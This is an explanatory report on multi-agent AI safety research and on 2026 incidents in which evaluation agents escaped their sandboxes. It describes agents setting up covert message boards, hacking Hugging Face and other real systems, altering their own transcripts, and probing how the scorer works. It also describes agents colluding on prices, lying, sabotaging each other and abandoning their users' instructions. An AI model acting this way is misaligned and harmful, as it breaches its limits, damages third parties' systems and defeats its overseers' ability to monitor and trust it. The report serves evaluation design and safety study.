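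*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 652 smaller tasks. In each, two agents add different features to the same program, working on separate copies and exchanging messages. The scorer then merges their work and tests both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

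The gap was much smaller when the project's researchers repeated the test in May 2026 with GPT-5.5. CooperBench (2026) reports that a single agent passed 56% of the tasks and a pair passed 51%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A team in which one agent led and merged the other's work, and both shared a task list and notes, passed 61%. Without the shared notes, the team's passes fell from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46.

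The smaller gap may not be due entirely to the newer model, because the pairs in May could also fetch each other's code, which the January pairs could not. This introduced a new failure in which both agents submitted identical code, typically because they had copied from each other and lost one of the two features. It happened in 32% of the pairs. The team's advantage over the single agent is also uncertain. The team took longer (a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds, against 3 minutes 50 seconds), and the results include no token counts, so they don't show whether a team would still do better using the same number of tokens.

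### Copies that choose alike

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work at the same moment. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work in the code, named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

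Agents can make the same choice without communicating, because all copies of a model start from the same token probabilities and often from nearly the same text. If each has a 60% chance of choosing a particular name, about 18 out of 30 will choose it.

Copies can also share rare mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a costly error on one occasion in 10,000, and a company runs 1,000 copies of it. If the error depends only on an unlucky choice of words, the copies err independently, and two or more make the error on the same occasion only about 0.5% of the time. But if an unusual situation, such as a strange price in a market feed, always triggers the error and arises on one occasion in 10,000, all 1,000 copies make it together. The average number of errors per occasion is 0.1 in both cases, so a single agent's error rate can't distinguish them. Yet 1,000 identical bad trades could ruin a bank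 that could easily absorb one.

Similar choices are especially harmful when agents share a resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

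Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied a simple game in which each agent decides every round, without communicating, whether to request one unit of a resource. With four agents and two units, the system overloads when three or four agents request one. Agents that flip coins overload it in 31.25% of rounds on average. Groups of smaller language models did so in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones in 72.5%.

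Mori and Johnson argue that agents with similar reasoning make their requests at the same times, but a shared habit of asking too often would be enough to explain the result. Four independent agents that each make a request in 74% of rounds would overload the system 72% of the time. The paper's data partly support this explanation. In groups of three agents with identical personality prompts, the agents' requests were almost uncorrelated from round to round, yet the overload rate ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since adding randomness would break up synchronised requests but would do little about agents that nearly always ask.

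The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence that greater ability makes overload worse, because it covers only 43 runs in total, which also differed in the agents' personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added.

A group can develop a preference that its members lack. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of up to about 10,000 copies of one model. Randomly paired agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match, and every agent remembers its last five encounters. Copies of Qwen with no history chose almost evenly between the words, but large populations always settled on the same one. With Llama 3.1, single agents preferred one word of a pair, while groups of six or more favoured the other.

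Above a certain population size, the same word won every time the agents reached agreement. That size was two agents for one combination of model and word pair, and about 10,000 for another. To simulate such large populations, the researchers recorded a model's probabilities for every possible memory and drew the agents' choices from those, a method they checked against direct runs of the models. The game is artificial, but it shows that asking one agent the same question thousands of times may not reveal what a group will do.

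### Deadlock

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested deadlock with the dining philosophers problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously and without communicating, GPT-5.2 groups deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups in 90%, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random. However, groups of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 agents all ate more meals per step than the random agents.

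Small changes to the rules solved most of the problem for Gemini. Deadlock fell to 0 of 20 episodes when the prompt specified which fork each agent should take first, and also when agents exchanged three rounds of messages before each move. A single round of messages left the rate at 87%. (After 20 episodes without a deadlock, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.)

Hasan and BusiReddyGari overstate their findings when they conclude that the rules of interaction determine whether a group deadlocks and the model's ability does not. GPT-5.2 did far better than Gemini under identical rules. Still, the paper's results suggest that a developer should try a clear rule about who goes first before paying for a stronger model.

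### Too little cooperation, or too much

Agents sometimes fail to help each other even when helping carries no penalty. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave groups of ten agents tasks that required information held by other members. They instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, and agents could send information without penalty. Over 20 rounds, groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asks, shares and submits. The smaller o3-mini reached 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%.

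The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to test whether agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so its agents could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made the requests and o3's agents answered them, the score was only 15%. The researchers found phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or prioritizing one's own tasks in 39% of the private notes that o3's agents wrote each round, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled the number of tasks that o3 completed.

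The same test is harder to interpret for o3-mini. Automating the requests lowered its score from 50% to 17%, although the change should only have removed a source of error. Perhaps the agents could not keep up with so many requests, in which case the low score isn't evidence that they chose to withhold information. Yadav and colleagues found no link between general ability and cooperation across their eight models, but eight models are too few to rule out a link.

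Agents may also discuss a decision and still ignore what only one of them knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as which candidate to hire. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

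In a market, by contrast, cooperation among sellers harms customers. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same under full competition. A price that stays well above cost would be a clearer sign of collusion. Removing a channel also may not stop agents from communicating, since some agents in evaluations have set up unauthorised channels.

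Training can make agents more or less likely to collude and lie. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Claude began to form cartels and lie in the simulation after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, when Anthropic left out that training and some business-specific training.

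### Agents with conflicting instructions

In the pricing game, the agents could all profit from an agreement. Anthropic also tested agents whose goals were incompatible. Three copies of one model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage those agents' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended with one agent locking the others out or did not settle. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, undid the damage and asked for a human to decide.

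The length of the test affects these figures. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In some Mythos episodes, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. A shorter test might have recorded these episodes as victories by force. The final outcome also leaves out harm done along the way. For example, an agent that apologises after two hours may already have taken a company's service offline.

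A truce also doesn't necessarily give users what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

### Newer models, larger groups and longer runs

Anthropic's newer models merge more of their changes and reach more truces, and Mythos 5 groups make much better use of what individual members know. Anthropic doesn't compare models on how similar their choices are or how much they collude, so it is less clear whether newer models improve on those failures. Better models may have less to gain from working in groups.

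*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with the same computing budget for teams and single agents. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the average score from 35% to 63% (a relative gain of 81%) because agents could research different parts of a question in parallel. On a Minecraft planning task where each step depends on the one before, teams of agents that did not communicate lowered the average score from 57% to 17% (a relative loss of 70%).

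Kim and colleagues report that adding agents seldom helped once a single agent scored above about 45%. This threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of validation cases on two benchmarks. They present it as a practical rule, not a universal law. Each case used only 20 tasks, so a single task changed the score by five percentage points.

An earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) states that teams of agents amplify errors 17.2 times without communication and 4.4 times with a coordinator. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, but the share of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for single agents.

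Most of this research compares models or rules. Few studies vary the size of the group or the length of the run while keeping the rest fixed:

| Study | Group sizes | Length of a run | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, game teams | 10 to 80 | 12 hours | Three prompts for each model and size |
| Anthropic, conflicting instructions | 3 | 4 hours | 120 episodes per model |
| Khatua and colleagues | 2, with a small test of 3 and 4 | Up to 100 actions per agent | 652 tasks; 46 in the size test |
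| Hasan and BusiReddyGari | 5 and 10 | Up to 30 steps | 20 or 30 episodes per condition |
| Yadav and colleagues | 10 and 20 | 10, 20 and 30 rounds | 5 runs per condition in the main test |
| Mori and Johnson | 3 and 4 | 30 to 100 rounds | 43 runs in total |
| Flint and colleagues | 2 to about 10,000, simulated | Up to 1,000 rounds | Repeated simulations |

In a small test by Khatua and colleagues, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature had the same independent chance of success, 68.6% for two agents would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that coordination itself became harder.

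DPBench found the opposite effect. Doubling the group from five to ten agents cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10%. The rate for random agents also fell, from 13% to zero, so part of the improvement comes from the puzzle itself rather than better coordination. A deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten agents than with five.

Yadav and colleagues found that doubling the group from 10 agents to 20 hardly changed o3's share of the optimum, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 79% to 73%, and roughly halved DeepSeek-R1's. They also report a dramatic fall in how efficiently agents finished tasks, but that comparison is faulty because the figures for 10 agents give the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted, while those for 20 match the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum. With longer runs, o3's share of the optimum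 rose from 15% over 10 rounds to 25% over 30.

Developers still publish few multi-agent evaluations. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the only ones in system cards were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

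## Evaluation agents that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a computer security benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, as separate attempts at separate tasks, but they formed a group. In laboratory experiments on groups, by contrast, researchers put agents together on purpose.

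Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote the METR report after six days at OpenAI's offices.

### From one message to 1,200 agents

The benchmark was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Probably 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved with the specified flaw, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task.

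By OpenAI's count, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been answered correctly by any model. That is fewer than the creators' estimate implies, perhaps because agents sometimes get the flag through another flaw.

From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. They ran without the safeguards that block hacking in OpenAI's products, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but the sandboxes relied on a shared internal service, and some agents found a way to exchange messages through it.

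METR traced the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack spread through the board in less than a day. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Then one agent confirmed that it could read data from Hugging Face's servers, and the share rose above 90%. The agents went on to run commands on 41 production workers, the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Activity dropped on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't find evidence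 of its own role until 20 July.

### Signs in May and June

Agents had been leaving each other messages for two months by then. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it didn't have and left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's report doesn't mention a pause in response.

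On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued until the service failed on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator access, took the service offline and restricted what agents could do with its replacement. OpenAI resumed its security evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

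OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why the communication mattered. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had also focused on internal coding work, not on research runs. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The July repairs closed one route for messages but did not undo what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the internal model while the message board and internet access were available, and some training tasks had rewarded it for going outside the permitted tools. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

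OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying this incident, so how well it would detect a different incident is unknown.

The activity may also have started earlier than OpenAI's report suggests. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, report evidence of agents getting around internet restrictions from at least 6 March, and of three attempts to hack public data providers in May and June. They link at least some of this activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI, but the linked activity may not include the earliest cases.

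### One discovery, hundreds of cases

If each of 20,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others, about two will succeed on average. The chance that at least one succeeds is 86%.

Suppose the first agent to find the channel leaves a message there, and the discovery spreads to 600 agents in total. The chance that no agent finds the channel stays the same, but almost everything else changes.

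| 20,000 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery | Agents stay isolated | Discovery spreads to 600 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that no agent uses the channel | 14% | 14% |
| Average number of agents that use it | 2 | about 520 |
| Chance that ten or more use it | 0.005% | 86% |

An evaluator who divided 600 cases by 20,000 attempts would estimate the per-attempt probability at 3%, which is 300 times too high. Nearly all of the cases follow from the first, so together they give little more information about the chance of discovery than a single case would. The formulas for independent attempts still give the chance of a first case, but they can't predict how many more will follow, which depends on how many agents can see the message and how many of them act on it.

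For the same reason, dividing 1,200 by the number of agents OpenAI launched doesn't give the chance that an isolated agent would have found the channel. The real chance was probably well above 1 in 10,000 for the internal model, given its training. METR also found that other agents had set up a separate message board about five hours before the main one, and that the agent behind the main board didn't know about it. At least two discoveries therefore seem to have happened independently on the same day. Measuring the rate properly would require many runs in which no agent could find anything another had left behind.

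OpenAI argues that the conditions were unusual. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the company gave a model the instructions and software that its products use, and the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks fell more than a hundredfold. In the invented example, a hundredfold reduction would lower the chance of a discovery among 20,000 agents from 86% to 2%. With 2 million agents, the chance would be 86% again, so a safeguard of this strength can be enough for a test but not for a widely used product.

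### Long budgets and persistence

Some agents had budgets large enough to run for several days. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task and turned to more forbidden methods as time went on. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. This could be because they had more time to explore after honest methods failed, or because they were still running when the board became busy. The participation rates alone can't separate these explanations.

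Difficulty mattered too. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. An evaluator who had tested the same agents only on solvable tasks might have seen very little of this behaviour.

The message board also let work continue after an agent's token budget ran out, so the budget did not limit how long a project could last. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. METR estimates that this second agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to the second agent. Later agents started with the results of earlier ones, so they weren't making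 fresh attempts in the usual sense.

Agents sometimes ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the others could learn from the results. Coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left, and several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. A lone agent can't learn from a test that ends its run, so METR concludes that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have. METR is less sure how much the cooperation helped overall. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer, which was their main aim.

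In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. One agent overrode its own objection, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back from particular actions, and one declined to take part at all. METR searched all of its transcripts, about 1,300, for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. The agents did not make these 1,300 decisions independently, because they were reading the same messages, many of which presented the attack as normal.

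### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as cheating by agents looking for the benchmark's solutions online. METR argues that the agents already had the answers, because within hours of the first message they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. According to METR, they kept going because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the scorer worked.

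The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. Their behaviour therefore depended on their beliefs about the scoring, which they had drawn from the published paper about the benchmark.

METR's evidence on motives comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. A model read their transcripts and tagged every motive it found. It tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs. Most agents had both tags. When the model had to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check the tags in detail, and says that an agent could want records of other runs either to learn about the scorer or to find solutions.

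Agents altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, so transcripts alone are not enough to establish what happened. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, though all of them looked like small tests. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report resolves the difference.

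### The investigators' access

OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The two organisations agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched ones that METR had described in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreed scope left out the activity in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour had arisen in training, OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. Readers must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of these subjects.

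Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes the narrow date range and OpenAI's failure to publish the prompt it gave the agents. METR partly makes up for the missing prompt by reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw, which makes it hard to blame the behaviour on a vague prompt.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions, but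 readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

METR could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and this was the most serious restriction on measuring the behaviour. The investigators could study one large event in detail but couldn't repeat it with smaller budgets, solvable tasks or no message board. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore say how often such a group would form again, or which of these conditions mattered most.

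OpenAI first supplied METR with about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR suspected that these covered only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at about 30%. OpenAI then provided a much fuller set. To test it, METR chose 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. It found the agents for 99 of them and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 4.7%, so the sample alone supports a figure of only about 95%. METR discovered the successful alterations only after receiving the fuller set.

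Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR saw no sign that it lied but could not rule this out. The rates also depend on how the model applied the criteria. It found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in altering transcripts, while earlier, looser versions of the search had put the figure at around 50%.

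### Past transcripts and later incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months. Anthropic identified all three incidents on the second day of its search. It had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

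The agents were told that they had no internet access and were in a simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open, so they reached real systems without breaking out of their test environment. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. No group of agents was involved, but the cases were not independent, because four of the six runs used the same scenario, whose fictional company happened to share its name with a real website.

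Six cases in 141,006 runs averages one in about 23,500, but the rate in that scenario was probably much higher. For example, if the scenario accounted for 400 of the runs, its rate would be one in 100. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports only that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. An average over many different tests can hide one badly designed scenario in which the failure is fairly common.

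The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then rejected the idea, and its actions affected 15 real systems. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour but says it would need more tests to be confident. The results for Mythos 5 and the newer model come from one run each, and a model that stopped only half the time would have a 50% chance of producing the newer model's result.

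UK AISI reported a similar case from its own tests in late July. It identified 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten of 122 runs. Most belonged to a single sustained line of activity by Mythos 5, so the 19 actions can't be treated as separate failures. The share of runs affected, 8%, is not comparable with the far lower share in Anthropic's review, because AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test, while Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

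Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, during a third-party alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Agents probed the research group's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but did not access any private data.

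## Designing a test for behaviour that appears only after many attempts

OpenAI and Anthropic learned of the 2026 intrusions from tests they were running for other purposes. An evaluator who sets out to find rare behaviour has to decide beforehand what to look for, how many attempts to make and when to stop. For example, a hypothetical company plans to sell an agent that tidies up customers' databases. A typical job takes the agent two hours and costs $2. The company worries mainly that the agent will delete records nobody asked it to delete.

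### Whose budget?

The company first needs a definition of failure that a scorer can apply. It counts a failure whenever the agent deletes a record outside its instructions, even if the agent later restores the record.

The number of attempts a test needs depends on whose use it imitates. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a customer who runs 1,000 jobs a year has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful deletion that year. With 10,000 such customers, the company should expect about 10,000 wrongful deletions a year. An attacker who wants the agent to destroy someone's data would choose the most promising request and keep repeating it, so an average over ordinary jobs is a poor guide to that risk. The company needs a separate test that measures ASR@N, with N set to the number of tries an attacker could realistically make.

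For ordinary use, the test jobs should resemble real ones. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes OpenAI's method for this. OpenAI replays past conversations, with privacy protections, to an unreleased model and simulates the results of any tools the model uses. The database company could do the same with old maintenance jobs.

Each attempt should also last as long as a real job, but agents sometimes stop too early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) mentions an experiment in which software pushed agents to continue after they had declared a task complete, which raised scores by 7% to 25% in three selected runs. Pushing agents this way makes sense in a test of the most a model can do, but the database company should do it only if its product will do the same.

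### How many attempts?

To have a chance c of seeing a behaviour with per-attempt probability p at least once, an evaluator needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

independent attempts. For a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour, n is 2,995, or about 3,000. (This is the 3/n bound turned around.)

It takes far fewer attempts to see a failure than to measure how often it happens. The company should expect about three failures in 3,000 attempts, but a count of three is compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000.

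| Aim, if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Attempts | Cost at $2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 2,995 | $6,000 |
| 99% chance of seeing at least one failure | 4,603 | $9,200 |
| Estimate the rate to within about 20% | 96,000 | $192,000 |
| 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved the rate | 47,000 per version | $188,000 |

The last row comes from a power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends doing one where possible. NAAIMES is a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The document covers good practice for outside evaluators but excludes tests of agents, of safeguards and of how likely a model is to misbehave, so it helps the database company more with procedure than with choosing a test.

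Two dollars an attempt is realistic for a modest agent task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that a public leaderboard spent $40,000 on 21,730 agent attempts, or $1.84 each. But the cost of running a whole benchmark varied by four orders of magnitude. At $85 an attempt, AISI's price for one long network attack, a 3,000-attempt test would cost $255,000.

### More requests or more repeats?

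The company can spend its 3,000 attempts on 3,000 different jobs or on a few jobs repeated many times. Suppose 1% of jobs are dangerous, perhaps because their instructions are ambiguous, and the agent fails on these 10% of the time and never on the rest. The average failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of seeing a failure depends heavily on how the company divides the attempts.

| Different jobs | Attempts at each | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
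|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 300 | 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 30 | 62% |
| 30 | 100 | 26% |

With only 30 jobs, the test has a 74% chance of including no dangerous job, and repeating those jobs can't fix that. A first pass is therefore better spent trying more jobs than repeating the same ones.

Repeats help identify which jobs are dangerous. The first pass would include about 30 dangerous jobs, but the agent would fail on only about three of them, so the company should also look for near misses, such as attempts in which the agent wrote a deletion command and then withdrew it. If it finds 20 suspicious jobs, it can run each another 50 times for $2,000. A job with a 10% failure rate has a 99.5% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts. If the jobs that fail have something in common, such as two tables with similar names, the company can write more jobs like them.

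Only the first pass gives the average rate. The company chose the jobs in the second pass because they produced failures in the first, so pooling the two sets of results would exaggerate the risk. For the same reason, the original failures shouldn't count towards the rates of individual jobs.

Automated methods can direct the later attempts, but they need enough information. In successive halving, an evaluator gives every candidate a small budget, drops the weaker half, and repeats this with the rest. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that this method reached its target for choosing a good software agent with 6.55% of the cost of a full evaluation. An evaluator could also use it to search for the most dangerous jobs, but after one or two attempts nearly every job would have no failures, so the method would drop half of the jobs almost at random. It should work better with a graded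 signal, such as how close the agent came to deleting something.

### Attempts that count for less than one

In the 30-job design, attempts at the same job are correlated because the job is either dangerous for all of them or safe for all of them. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between two attempts at the same job. The chance that two attempts at the same job both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If the attempts were independent, it would be 1 in a million. Dividing the difference between these two probabilities by the variance of a single attempt, p × (1 − p), gives a ρ of about 0.1.

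Suppose there are n attempts in groups of m, and each attempt has variance σ². The variance of a group's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

m × σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n

An average of independent attempts would have variance σ²/n, so the n correlated attempts are worth only

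effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.1, 1,000 attempts in ten groups of 100 give as much information as 1,000/10.9, or about 92, independent attempts. Adding more attempts to each group hardly helps, because ten groups of any size cannot give more information than 10/ρ, or 100, independent attempts.

The 30-job design has an effective sample size of 275, which implies a 24% chance of seeing a failure. The exact chance is 26%. The estimate differs because the effective sample size formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing a rare event, but the estimate is close enough for planning.

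Like attempts at the same job, attempts that use the same server or test database, or run on the same afternoon, may be correlated, so the company should spread attempts across servers, databases and times. It can estimate ρ from a trial run if the trial contains enough failures. If the failure is rare, the trial usually won't contain enough, and the company will have to estimate ρ from near misses or assume a pessimistic value.

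### Isolated attempts, then shared ones

The company should first isolate every attempt, with a fresh copy of the database and no files, accounts or messages left over from other attempts. Otherwise one agent's discovery can lead to hundreds of cases, as it did in the July 2026 incident, and the count no longer gives a per-attempt probability.

Attempts are hard to isolate when agents can reach the internet. Anderson writes that in UK AISI's tests that month, copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. OpenAI (2026) adds that its GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public. Attempts with different models had therefore affected one another, even though an evaluator might reasonably have treated them as independent.

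Anderson argues that a group can lack safety properties that all its members have, and can have dangerous abilities that none of them has. The company therefore needs a separate test in which, say, 20 agents work on the same database at once, counting each episode as one attempt. If sharing the database made no difference and each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, about 2% of episodes would contain a deletion. Sixty episodes would cost $2,400, and if none contained a deletion, the 95% upper bound on the deletion rate would be 5% per episode. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 episodes without a deletion and cost $120,000.

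If a failure can spread between agents, the company can trigger it deliberately instead of waiting for one to start by chance. It can place a note in the shared files in which an earlier agent describes breaking a rule, then count how many agents follow the example. This estimates how far such behaviour spreads, while the isolated test estimates how often it starts. Running the same jobs with only a shared database, and then with messages as well, would show which of the two contributes to the spread.

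### When to stop

An evaluator who stops at the first failure and reports one failure in n attempts will, on average, exaggerate the risk. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, these reports will average about 7 in 1,000, because an early failure gives a very high figure. If the evaluator plans to stop at the r-th failure, for r of at least 2, the unbiased estimate is (r − 1)/(n − 1). Restarting the test after a failure understates the risk. At the same true rate, an evaluator who blames each failure on a bug and restarts, up to three tries in all, has a 14% chance of getting a clean record over 3,000 attempts, compared with 5% for a single try.

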